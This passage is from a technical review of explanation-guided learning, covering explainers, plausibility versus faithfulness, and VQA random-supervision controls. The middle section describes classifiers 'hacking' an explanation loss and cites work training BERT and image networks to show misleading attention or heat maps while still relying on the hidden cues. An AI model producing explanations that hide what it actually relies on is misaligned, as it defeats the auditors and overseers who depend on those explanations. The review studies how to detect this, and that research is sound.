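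Object masks also stop working when the cue overlaps with the object. The colour cast in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment covered the clothing as well as the background, so cutting out the clothing kept the cue in the training image. Accuracy and reliance improved less, and less consistently, than they did for patches and backgrounds. Many real cues probably overlap with the object too, such as the tint of a particular scanner or stain. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that relevant and misleading features can't always be separated in space, and Yang notes that real biases may overlap, or be weaker or less clearly defined than those in the benchmarks.

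Simplicity matters because networks learn some cues much more readily than others. In the clothing experiments, networks did better on the patch alone than on the clothing alone, even when the patch had matched the class in only half of the training images. When backgrounds and colour casts matched the class equally often, networks relied mostly on the clothing. A small patch of uniform colour is therefore unusually easy for networks to learn, and a benchmark built on it gives EGL a large error to correct. When the original model relies on a cue only slightly, there is less to gain, and the drawbacks of the extra loss may outweigh the benefit.

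Yang's third dataset, RedMeat, is closer to an ordinary problem. It contains photographs of five meat dishes. The training set has some wrong labels and misleading context, such as sauces, and the test set is cleaner. Yang's method raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 73.2% and accuracy on the worst class from 48.0% to 60.9%. These gains are encouraging signs that the method can help with untidy cues that nobody planted. But the groups compared are the dishes, so the result supports better generalisation and can't show whether the network stopped using the sauces.

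Failure on a planted cue is therefore more informative than success. A method that can't stop a model from relying on a grey square in a corner, even with a perfect mask for every image, is unlikely to correct for anything subtler. Success shows that the method can remove one cue that somebody has masked. To learn more, researchers could plant two cues, provide masks for only one, and break both at test time. If breaking the unmasked cue lowers accuracy less than it does after ordinary training, the method has also reduced the model's reliance on a cue it had no mask for. If breaking it lowers accuracy more, the training has probably shifted the model's reliance from the masked cue to the unmasked one.

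## Satisfying the explanation loss without changing what the model uses

An optimiser can lower an explanation loss by changing only what the explainer measures, while the model keeps using the same features. How easily the optimiser finds such a change depends largely on how much of the network the explainer covers.

### Local and global explainers

A Transformer classifier usually bases its answer on the vector of a special classification token, which collects information from the words over several layers. Top-layer attention is a local explainer that describes how much the classification token takes from each position in the last layer. By then, the lower layers have already mixed information from different words, so a high weight on "brilliant" means the model takes information from that position, some of which may come from other words.

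A global explainer traces contributions through all the layers to the input words. Attention rollout, the simplest one for Transformers, multiplies the attention matrices of the layers together:

$$R=\tilde{A}^{L}\tilde{A}^{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}^{1},\qquad \tilde{A}^{l}=\tfrac{1}{2}A^{l}+\tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Row *i* of *A*<sup>l</sup> contains layer *l*'s attention weights from position *i* to every position, and *L* is the number of layers. The identity matrix *I* is there because each layer adds its output to its input, so a position keeps part of its old vector. The explanation is the row of *R* for the classification token.

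Suppose a two-layer model reads a review in which a person marked "brilliant" but not "Tuesday". In the first layer, the classification token, "brilliant" and "Tuesday" all put their full attention on "Tuesday". In the second layer, the classification token puts its full attention on "brilliant". The two explainers give:

| | Classification token | "brilliant" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
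| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A loss on top-layer attention would be zero here, even though "Tuesday" contributes twice as much as "brilliant" according to rollout. Half of the final vector comes from the classification token's earlier vector and half from the vector at the "brilliant" position, and each of those vectors is half "Tuesday".

Guiding top-layer attention sends some gradient to the lower layers, because their outputs determine the top layer's attention weights. But it doesn't penalise a lower layer for attending to "Tuesday". Ferreira and colleagues derive the gradient of rollout and find an extra term that passes through the attention weights of every layer below. A loss on rollout should therefore restrict more of the computation, though rollout still leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer and the size of the vectors that attention combines.

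Input gradients cover the whole network, but they only describe very small changes to the input. Suppose the leaf classifier's answer jumps from "healthy" to "infected" when the brightness of the agar passes 0.5, and every training image has a brightness of about 0.2 or 0.8. The slope is nearly zero at both values, so a gradient penalty would be nearly zero, even though swapping the backgrounds would reverse every answer. Training with a gradient penalty doesn't have to produce such a model. On DecoyMNIST, the penalty restored accuracy on digits with randomly shaded squares, so that network had stopped depending on the shade.

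### Earlier demonstrations

Two papers from 2019 deliberately changed models' explanations. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* fine-tuned image classifiers so that their heat maps changed while their accuracy stayed almost the same. One experiment altered the Grad-CAM maps of ResNet50, a standard image network, during adversarial training, without much loss of accuracy on normal or adversarial images. According to the paper, this is possible because decision boundaries with radically different gradients can classify the same test images almost equally well.

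*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained text models, including BERT, to move attention away from a set of "impermissible" words. The models still relied on those words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. These models produced the misleading weights themselves, whereas earlier critics of attention had searched after training for alternative weights that would give the same prediction but that no model had produced.

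The loss behind that deception is very close to an ordinary explanation loss. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, adapted it for EGL by adding up the attention on every word that annotators had not marked:

$$L_{AM}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\,\notin\,H}a_t$$

where *n* is the number of words, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the attention on word *t* and *H* is the set of marked words. The same kind of penalty can mislead an auditor or guide a model, depending on what else changes when the attention does. The 2019 papers establish that a misleading result is possible, but not how often it happens when researchers honestly want the model to rely on the marked words.

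### Six explainers for one sentiment classifier

Ferreira and colleagues looked for this in ordinary EGL, using a set-up based on *ER-Test* (2022), a framework for testing such methods on unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a Transformer that accepts long texts, on 6,920 sentences from film reviews, with highlights derived from phrase-level sentiment annotations. Unless noted otherwise, their results are averages over 15 training runs that differ only in their random seed.

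The team guided one of three explainers at a time: top-layer attention, attention rollout, or input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. The explanation loss was the mean absolute difference between the model explanation and the human highlights. ALTI and DecompX were too slow to use in training, so the team used them only as checks. ALTI accounts for the vectors that attention combines and aggregates over the layers much as rollout does. DecompX also includes the feed-forward parts and carries each word's contribution through the network. They ran DecompX both with and without the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns the final vector into an answer.

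The first experiment used joint training, the usual weighted sum of label loss and explanation loss. The table shows plausibility on held-out film-review sentences, as AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Guided explainer | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
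| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised the attention score by 43 points, but of the other five scores, only ALTI's rose noticeably, perhaps because ALTI includes the top layer in its aggregation. On 50 Yelp reviews, the attention score rose from 51.9 to 69.7, while the score for DecompX without the head fell from 60.3 to 59.3.

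Two further checks supported the same conclusion. Ferreira and colleagues computed plausibility separately for each layer and found that guiding attention changed it only in the top layer. They also used Kendall's rank correlation to compare how the same explainer ranked the words of a text for two different models. Pairs of models trained without EGL showed how much the rankings vary between seeds. For every explainer except attention itself, the rankings for a guided and an unguided model were about as similar as those for two unguided models. Rank correlation adds to the AUC results because it can also detect a reshuffle among the unmarked words, while AUC detects only movement towards or away from the marked ones.

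Ferreira and colleagues describe the classifier as "hacking" the loss by keeping implausible computation in lower layers, where top-layer attention doesn't reflect it. Alternatively, the lower layers may already have gathered most of what the classifier needs, so the top layer's attention can change a lot without affecting the answer. The evidence fits both explanations equally well, and under either one the 43-point gain is weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

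The guidance barely took effect for rollout, whose own plausibility rose by less than one point, so the rollout row isn't evidence that guiding a global explainer doesn't work. To find out how much improvement was possible, the team trained models on the explanation loss alone. These models reached a plausibility of 89.0 for attention, 89.4 for rollout and 84.3 for input × gradient. Joint training with the label loss therefore achieved about 81% of the possible improvement for attention, 9% for input × gradient and 1% for rollout.

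The team had chosen the weight of the explanation loss from three values (0.6, 1.0 and 1.4), taking the one that gave the lowest label loss. When they later tried weights up to 100, with five runs per weight, the explanation loss did fall to its minimum for both attention and rollout, but the label loss rose, though less for attention. That makes sense if top-layer attention is largely free to change, whereas lowering the loss on rollout removes computation that the classifier needs.

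### Putting a ceiling on the explanation loss

In joint training, the optimiser can accept a high explanation loss in return for a lower label loss. Constrained optimisation removes that option:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *L*<sub>cls</sub> is the label loss, *L*<sub>expl</sub> is the explanation loss and *b* is the ceiling. Ferreira and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which in its standard form replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight μ changes during training:

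$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)+\mu\big(L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)-b\big)$$

While the explanation loss is above *b*, the bracket is positive and μ grows, which puts increasing weight on reducing that loss. Once the explanation loss falls below *b*, μ shrinks and the label loss dominates again.

They set *b* close to the lowest loss that training on explanations alone had reached. For rollout, that loss was 0.031 on the validation data, and they accepted only versions of the network within 10% of it. Joint training had left the rollout loss at 0.064, and no joint run for any of the three explainers met the 10% limit.

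| Explainer under the ceiling | Its plausibility, before and after | DecompX with head | DecompX without head | F1, film sentences | F1, full film reviews | F1, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
| Rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 |

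Attention's plausibility rose even more than before, by 52 points, while DecompX's fell slightly. The study's summary says this version classifies shifted data better, but its F1 was lower than the baseline's on three of the four large shifted test sets. These differences were well within the variation between seeds.

Guiding rollout under the ceiling changed all the other explainers' scores too. DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the head and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it. DecompX is the more convincing check here because ALTI aggregates layers much as rollout does and might rise for that reason alone. On the Yelp reviews, DecompX without the head rose only from 60.3 to 67.9, so much of the shift towards human-marked words did not carry over to unfamiliar text.

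The classifier also got worse on film sentences and on all four shifted test sets, where F1 fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Input × gradient under the ceiling was even worse on shifted data and very unstable. Only about one seed in three lowered both losses, and the team trained extra models until it had 15 that did, so the averages in that row exclude the failed runs.

These drops don't establish that relying more on human-marked words is harmful in general. The ceiling was close to the strictest possible one, so the classifier could make little use of words the annotators left unmarked. For rollout, joint training achieved about 1% of the possible gain in plausibility and training with the ceiling achieved over 99%, so the comparison on shifted data includes no intermediate levels. Ferreira and colleagues ask how much additional plausibility is desirable. Training with several looser ceilings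 and measuring F1 on shifted data for each would test this directly.

A model trained only on the explanation loss, with rollout as the guided explainer, scored 83.3 on DecompX without the head and 77.1 with it. That is about as high as the classifier trained under the ceiling, though this model was never trained to predict labels. A model can therefore score high on plausibility under several explainers without being able to do the task.

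### Fewer bad seeds

Although joint training hardly changed the non-guided explanations, guiding attention slightly raised average F1 on all four large shifted test sets and reduced the spread between seeds:

| Shifted test set | F1 without EGL | F1 with guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 93.1 ± 2.4 |
| Yelp | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
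| Amazon | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the 15 seeds. Ferreira and colleagues plotted the individual runs and saw that a few poor ones accounted for much of the difference in averages. Suppose 12 of 15 ordinary runs score 93 and the other three score 83, for an average of 91. A method that prevents the three failures raises the average to 93 without improving a typical run.

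Avoiding failures is still useful, especially because they are hard to recognise in advance. Neither F1 on film sentences nor plausibility predicted which runs would do well on full film reviews, whether plausibility was measured on the training domain or on the shifted data. So a developer who has only in-domain data can't train 15 models and discard the ones that would do poorly after the shift.

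The missing correlation with plausibility is weaker evidence than it may seem. Under ordinary training, the standard deviation of plausibility between seeds was only 1.6 points for DecompX with the head. With so little variation, only a very strong relationship would be detectable in 15 runs. The comparison between training methods is more informative, because plausibility differed by more than 20 points and the classifiers with higher plausibility did worse on shifted data. This comparison rules out the simplest account, in which guided attention improved the classifier's F1 by making it rely on better words. Some other effect of the extra loss probably prevented the bad runs, and a control with random highlights would help to identify it.

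### Checking with explainers left out of training

Evaluators should score an EGL model with explainers that were not used in the loss. Once a model is trained on an explainer's output, that output is no longer independent evidence of what the model uses, much as a language model's written reasoning is no longer independent evidence once training rewards how it looks. If an explainer works layer by layer, evaluators should report results for several layers, because a change in only the guided layer suggests that the rest of the computation stayed the same.

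Researchers should also report how far training lowered the explanation loss, by giving its value without EGL, with EGL and at the lowest level that training on the explanation loss alone can reach. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether the guidance lowered the loss but failed to change the model, or barely lowered the loss at all. A small explanation loss is easy to overinterpret because the lowest reachable value differs between explanation methods. In the same study, it was 0.030 for attention and 0.349 for input × gradient.

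The vision experiments by Friedrich and colleagues show how the check works when guidance has succeeded. The last three columns give the share of the grey square in DecoyMNIST that each explainer highlighted. CE has no explanation loss, so all three explainers are independent of its training:

| Method | Accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EGL | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
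| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| CE | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

The penalty looks clearly better than CE when measured with input gradients, the guided explainer. But the two methods score similarly with the other two explainers and in accuracy on the randomly shaded squares, so input gradients overstated the difference.

A non-guided explainer should also work differently from the guided one. Dembinsky and colleagues guided plain gradients and then compared six explainers on their pictures of clothing. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, both built from gradients, improved along with the guided explainer. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, for SHAP (which estimates contributions by hiding many combinations of features) and for occlusion (which covers one patch at a time). SmoothGrad only averages the guided explainer's output, so its agreement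 adds very little evidence that the model itself changed.

The change can also be partly real and partly apparent. In the same study, a combination of four EGL losses improved a network trained on images where a coloured patch matched the clothing in 95% of cases. Accuracy rose with random patches and on clothing alone, and fell on the patch alone. The heat maps moved towards the clothing, but their faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had changed more than the network's behaviour, so the maps now understated how much it still depended on the patch. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

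### What non-guided explainers can miss

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) note in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that explainers often disagree with each other, even about a single text. Friedrich and colleagues' results for skin lesions are another example of disagreement. CDEP guides contextual decomposition, so input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME were all non-guided. After training with CDEP, the share of the coloured patch that the maps highlighted fell from 35% to 5% with Grad-CAM and from 33% to 26% with input gradients, but rose from 64% to 67% with LIME. An evaluator who used only one of these explainers could have reported a large success, a small one or a slight failure.

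Agreement between explainers is also less reassuring when they share assumptions. ALTI and DecompX, for example, build on the same method for splitting up a layer's attention. Ferreira and colleagues tested how faithful their explainers were by removing words and found ALTI and DecompX the most faithful, but they ran that test on the classifier trained without EGL. EGL may change how well an explainer works, so the guided classifiers need the same test.

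A non-guided explainer can also miss a real change. Herrewijnen and colleagues guided the attention of BERT and DeBERTa, a related language model, on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, and checked the results with SHAP. SHAP's agreement with the human highlights didn't follow the changes in attention, which extends the basic finding beyond one model and one task. They then planted a cue in a set of 500 film reviews by changing the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of them, so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. A classifier that relies on this cue should misclassify nearly all test reviews with the opposite punctuation.

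When a quarter of the reviews contained the cue, BERT's F1 on the reversed test was 0.07 after ordinary training and 0.27 after one version of guided training. When three quarters contained it, DeBERTa's F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.37. Both models still relied heavily on punctuation, but clearly less than after ordinary training, and larger weights on the explanation loss generally reduced that reliance further. SHAP's agreement with the highlights did not reflect this improvement.

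AUC may have stayed the same partly because it is insensitive to changes in a few tokens. Suppose a review has 30 marked words and 270 other tokens, 15 of which are punctuation marks. Even if all 15 drop from the top of SHAP's ranking to the bottom, AUC rises by only 15/270, or about 0.06. The share of SHAP's scores that falls on punctuation would be a much more sensitive measure, but evaluators can use it only if they know the cue. An unchanged AUC is therefore weaker evidence of unchanged reliance than a reversed-cue test would be.

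This also matters for the sentiment study, because Ferreira and colleagues had no planted cue and inferred reliance entirely from explainers. They used one task and one pre-trained model. DecompX and ALTI ran out of memory or time on long reviews, so all six explainers could be compared on shifted data only for 50 short Yelp reviews. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct drafted the highlights for those reviews, and the researchers corrected them. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but Kamp and colleagues found that the effect of guided attention on classification varied with both the task and the type of model. The conclusion that top-layer attention is a poor target for guidance is fairly secure, because it follows from how the layers work and the measurements agree with it. It is much less certain whether stronger guidance of a global explainer usually reduces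 accuracy.

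## Separating better explanations from better accuracy

EGL usually changes both a model's answers and its explanations, so a change in one is easily mistaken for a change in the other. A more accurate model tends to score higher on plausibility even if training didn't improve its explanations. The extra loss can also raise accuracy even if what the annotators marked contributes nothing. Gao and colleagues observe in their survey that most work on EGL still evaluates explanations independently of task performance, so it can't rule out either possibility.

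### How accuracy alone can raise the explanation score

Suppose a model's heat maps have a mean IoU of 0.5 with the human masks when its answer is correct and 0.2 when its answer is wrong. Write *c* and *w* for these two averages and *a* for accuracy. The mean IoU over all images is

$$m=a\,c+(1-a)\,w$$

At an accuracy of 60%, the mean score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If accuracy rises to 80%, the mean rises to 0.44, although neither *c* nor *w* has changed. The increase is the gap between *c* and *w* times the gain in accuracy, or 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This is a composition effect, in which the mean rises because more images belong to the group with the better maps. More training data or a better optimiser could produce the same increase without any explanation loss.

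Reporting *c* and *w* separately removes this effect but introduces a smaller problem, because the groups contain different images before and after training. Suppose that out of 100 images, training corrects 20 wrong answers without changing any heat maps. The correct group now has 60 maps with an IoU of 0.5 and 20 with 0.2, so its mean falls from 0.5 to 0.425. It is safer to compare the two models on the images that both answer correctly, and separately on those both answer wrongly.

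The evaluator also has to explain the same class in both models. Most explainers explain the score of one class, usually the predicted one. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, its map shows the evidence for "cat", which may be the cushion the dog is lying on. Once the network classifies the image correctly, the map shows the evidence for "dog". IoU then rises partly because the map explains a different class. Using the true class for both models avoids this.

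When measuring faithfulness, it is usually better to explain the predicted class than the correct one. Ying and colleagues compared the two on visual question answering, using an explainer that hides every region of an image except one and records the output. Comprehensiveness was 22.4 points when they explained the predicted answer and 18.2 when they explained the correct one. Some of that difference arises because comprehensiveness tracks the probability of the predicted answer.

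### Crossing the answers with the maps

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced GRADIA, proposes a "reasonability matrix" that sorts images by whether the model's answer is correct and whether its attention is reasonable. "Attention" here means a Grad-CAM heat map. An annotator judges a map reasonable only if the highlighted area contains the details needed to classify the image and no unnecessary ones.

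They tested this on 5,000 photographs labelled as showing a man or a woman. After ordinary training, an annotator drew masks for the 295 validation images (out of 750) where the network's answer was wrong or its map unreasonable. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the network on labels alone and another with GRADIA's explanation loss. Three people judged the maps for 750 test images, with the majority deciding. Each cell gives the number of images for the copy without the explanation loss, then for the copy with it:

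| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 306 → 518 | 310 → 104 |
| Wrong answer | 33 → 94 | 101 → 34 |

The explanation loss barely changed accuracy (82.1% to 82.9%), but the share of reasonable maps rose from 45% to 82%. Almost none of that rise is a composition effect from having more correct answers. Without the explanation loss, reasonable maps were 25 points more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, so the 0.8-point gain in accuracy accounts for 0.2 points of the rise. The rest came from increases within each group, from 50% to 83% among correct answers and from 25% to 73% among wrong ones.

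The explanation loss also has a drawback that the overall scores don't show. Without the loss, 90% of answers with a reasonable map were correct, compared with 75% of those with an unreasonable map. With it, the figures were 85% and 75%. A reasonable map became a weaker sign of a correct answer because the number of wrong answers with reasonable maps almost tripled. Someone who accepts every answer with a reasonable map would therefore be wrong more often.

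The matrix separates plausibility from accuracy, as intended. It provides no evidence about reliance, because people judged the output of the same explainer that the loss had guided.

### When random marks work as well as human ones

The opposite mistake is to credit human explanations with a gain in accuracy that they did not cause. The best-known case comes from visual question answering, where EGL methods had produced large gains on the VQA-CPv2 benchmark. This benchmark rearranges an older dataset, VQAv2, so that the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. For example, the more common answer to yes-or-no questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set. A network that answers from the question alone therefore does badly.

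UpDn, a standard network that weighs up vectors for the regions detected in an image, scores 40.1% on this test. Two EGL methods, HINT and SCR, had improved on it by 8 to 10 points, and the accepted reason was that they made the network use the right parts of the image. Both methods work with the sensitivity of an answer *a* to an image region *v*<sub>i</sub>:

$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_j \frac{\partial P(a\mid I,Q)}{\partial v_{ij}}$$

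where *I* is the image, *Q* is the question and *j* runs over the numbers in the region's vector. HINT penalises the network if sensitivity ranks the regions in a different order from the human importance scores. SCR needs only a division into important and unimportant regions. It penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, and then if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

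In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human importance scores with meaningless ones. This random-supervision control keeps the training the same but removes the content of the explanations. They fine-tuned a trained UpDn with human scores, "irrelevant" scores (one minus the human score), fixed random scores, and random scores redrawn every epoch. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on the shifted test set of VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, where training and test answers have similar frequencies.

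| Importance scores | HINT, shifted | SCR, shifted | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On shifted data, the choice of scores made a difference of at most 0.2 points, compared with a total gain of 8 or 9. Welch's t-tests between the variants gave *p* values of 0.3 or more. The differences are small enough to show that the choice of scores contributed little to the gain, although a non-significant test doesn't by itself prove that two methods are equal.

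The variants also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human scores matched the other HINT variants on which questions it got right or wrong for 90% to 92% of the test set, but matched plain UpDn for only 84%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the variants don't work in fundamentally different ways. However, the irrelevant and random HINT variants matched each other even more often, at 94% to 97%, so human scores probably changed which questions the model got right without changing its total accuracy.

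### The regularisation account

Shrestha and colleagues think that the extra loss acts as a regulariser, making the network rely less on how common each answer was in training. This helps when answer frequencies differ between training and test, and hurts when they match. Consistent with this, accuracy fell on the VQA-CPv2 training set, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and also on VQAv2.

The breakdown by question type also looks much like what a network would show if it had merely become less inclined to answer "no". On yes-or-no questions, HINT with human scores raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2%, and SCR raised it to 70.3%. On counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, HINT scored 13.8% and SCR 11.5%, compared with 12.0% for UpDn. On all other questions, both methods gained less than a point.

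As a direct test, they added a penalty that uses no image regions at all and trains the network to give every answer a score of zero:

$$L=\text{BCE}\big(P(A),A_{gt}\big)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}\big(P(A),\mathbf{0}\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, *P*(*A*) contains the scores for all possible answers, and *A*<sub>gt</sub> contains the correct targets. Applying this penalty to all the training data raised accuracy on the shifted test to 48.2%, and applying it to a fixed 1% of the data raised accuracy to 48.9%. A penalty that uses no explanations can therefore match the gains from HINT and SCR on this benchmark.

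The penalty's mechanism is less clear than the account suggests. For an answer with target *t*, the score that minimises this loss is *t*/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 a perfectly fitted network would halve every score and keep the same top answer. The gain probably depends on how brief fine-tuning changes the network before it converges. The experiments also lack a network fine-tuned on the same subset with only the label loss, so they don't show how much the additional training contributes by itself.

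Identical totals can hide differences between question types, just as a mean IoU can hide differences between right and wrong answers. SCR did better with fixed random scores than with human scores on yes-or-no questions (74.7% against 70.3%), but worse on "other" questions (45.1% against 48.0%). These differences cancel out, so both versions score 49.1% overall. The "other" questions have many possible answers and are harder to guess, so the human scores may have provided some useful information there. This evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs.

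HINT and SCR also made little use of the human annotations. After HINT training with human scores, the rank correlation between the network's sensitivity and those scores was 0.10, up from 0.01. The region with the highest sensitivity was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a method that used the annotations properly would do better.

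The input may have been part of the problem. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the vector for a region often doesn't contain what the image shows there. If the detector misses a cat, a human annotation marking the cat directs the network to a vector with no information about cats, so the annotation is close to random. They report that EGL methods can be much more effective when the inputs used in training and testing contain the relevant information.

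Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy along with test accuracy, because a network that uses the right regions shouldn't get much worse on its training data. A large drop in training accuracy is a useful warning sign but not a strict test, since a network can also lose training accuracy when it stops using a misleading cue, as the leaf classifier did when it could no longer use the agar.

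### A method that does need the human marks

Ying and colleagues designed VISFIS partly as a reply to this result. Its training loss adds four terms to the ordinary label loss:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{Task}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{Suff}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{Unc}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{Align}}+\lambda_5L_{\text{Inv}}$$

The sufficiency term is the label loss on an input that contains only the regions people marked as important. The uncertainty term pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all answers when it sees only unimportant regions. The alignment term rewards cosine similarity between the model's explanation scores and the human ones. The invariance term penalises any importance the explainer assigns to unmarked regions. The last two terms need an explainer. Plain input gradients worked best in tuning, ahead of slower methods that hide regions.

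The researchers used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with exact masks for each question. GQA has photographs with boxes around the objects that each question refers to. For VQA-HAT, annotators revealed parts of a blurred image with a mouse. The researchers grouped the questions in each dataset by their first few words and split each group, 80% to one side and 20% to the other, so that answer patterns learned in training would be less useful on the shifted test set. On VQA-HAT they left out yes-or-no and counting questions, which removes the kind of question that produced most of the gain on VQA-CPv2.

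The baseline is UpDn without EGL. "Random subsets" is UpDn with the sufficiency term applied to newly drawn random regions, so it needs no annotation.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random subsets | 71.7 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
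| VISFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VISFIS, random marks | 69.7 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VISFIS gained 7.0 points over the baseline on shifted CLEVR-XAI data, but with random marks it lost 3.5. Regularisation alone can't explain the gain, so the human marks must have contributed. HINT and SCR were within about 1.5 points of the baseline on all three shifted sets, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues' findings.

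VISFIS with human marks beat VISFIS with random marks by 10.5 points, but part of that gap arose because the random marks lowered accuracy. The fairer comparison is with random subsets, the best method that needs no annotation, which reached 39.1%. VISFIS with human marks beat that by 4.7 points, which is the combined gain from everything VISFIS adds.

Even that figure may be high. The team repeated the experiment on three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI, where VISFIS beat the baseline by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. The team describes these gains as generally similar. They are similar to each other, but each is less than half the 7.0-point gain on the main split. The main split was much harder, with a baseline accuracy of 37% compared with 50% to 59% on the others. VISFIS added 1.1 points to LXMERT, a pre-trained Transformer that already scored 73.8% on the shifted test. The direction of the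 effect is well supported, and its typical size on this dataset is probably 2 or 3 points.

### Which terms learned from the marks

To see which terms used the human marks, Ying and colleagues gave fixed random marks to one term at a time and human marks to the other three:

| Term with random marks | CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution | CLEVR-XAI, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 43.8 |
| Sufficiency | 69.9 | 36.7 |
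| Alignment | 71.3 | 39.6 |
| Uncertainty | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 72.6 | 44.2 |

Random marks in the sufficiency term wiped out the whole gain, even though training on random subsets of regions had helped. The random-subset method redraws the regions every time, so over many epochs the network trains on each question with many different parts of the image. With fixed random marks, a question about a red cube might always come without the red cube, and the network can then lower the loss only by memorising the answer or guessing from the question. A "random" control can thus help or harm depending on whether the marks change, although for HINT and SCR it made no difference.

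Random marks in the invariance term did no damage. This term is closely related to the loss of Ross and colleagues, because both shrink gradients outside the marked area. The result supports the suspicion that shrinking gradients can help regardless of where the annotators drew the mask, at least when other terms already supply the human information. This may not hold when the misleading cue is planted in one known place, because the benefit then depends heavily on whether the penalty covers that place. When Friedrich and colleagues moved the masks away from the planted square in DecoyMNIST, the input-gradient penalty lost most of its benefit.

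### Do accurate models have more plausible explanations?

Over all the models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, there was no clear correlation between accuracy and mean plausibility (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). They measured plausibility by rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied here by 100. VISFIS, the most accurate method, scored 22.7, below the baseline's 28.8. The model with only the alignment term had the most plausible explanations (37.2) and a shifted accuracy of 41.6%, so choosing among these models by plausibility would have missed the most accurate one.

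A relationship between plausibility and correctness did appear when the researchers looked at single predictions and accounted for faithfulness. They sorted about 4 million predictions into three levels of faithfulness, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and fitted a curve relating plausibility to the chance of a correct answer. Among the most faithful explanations, that chance rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness.

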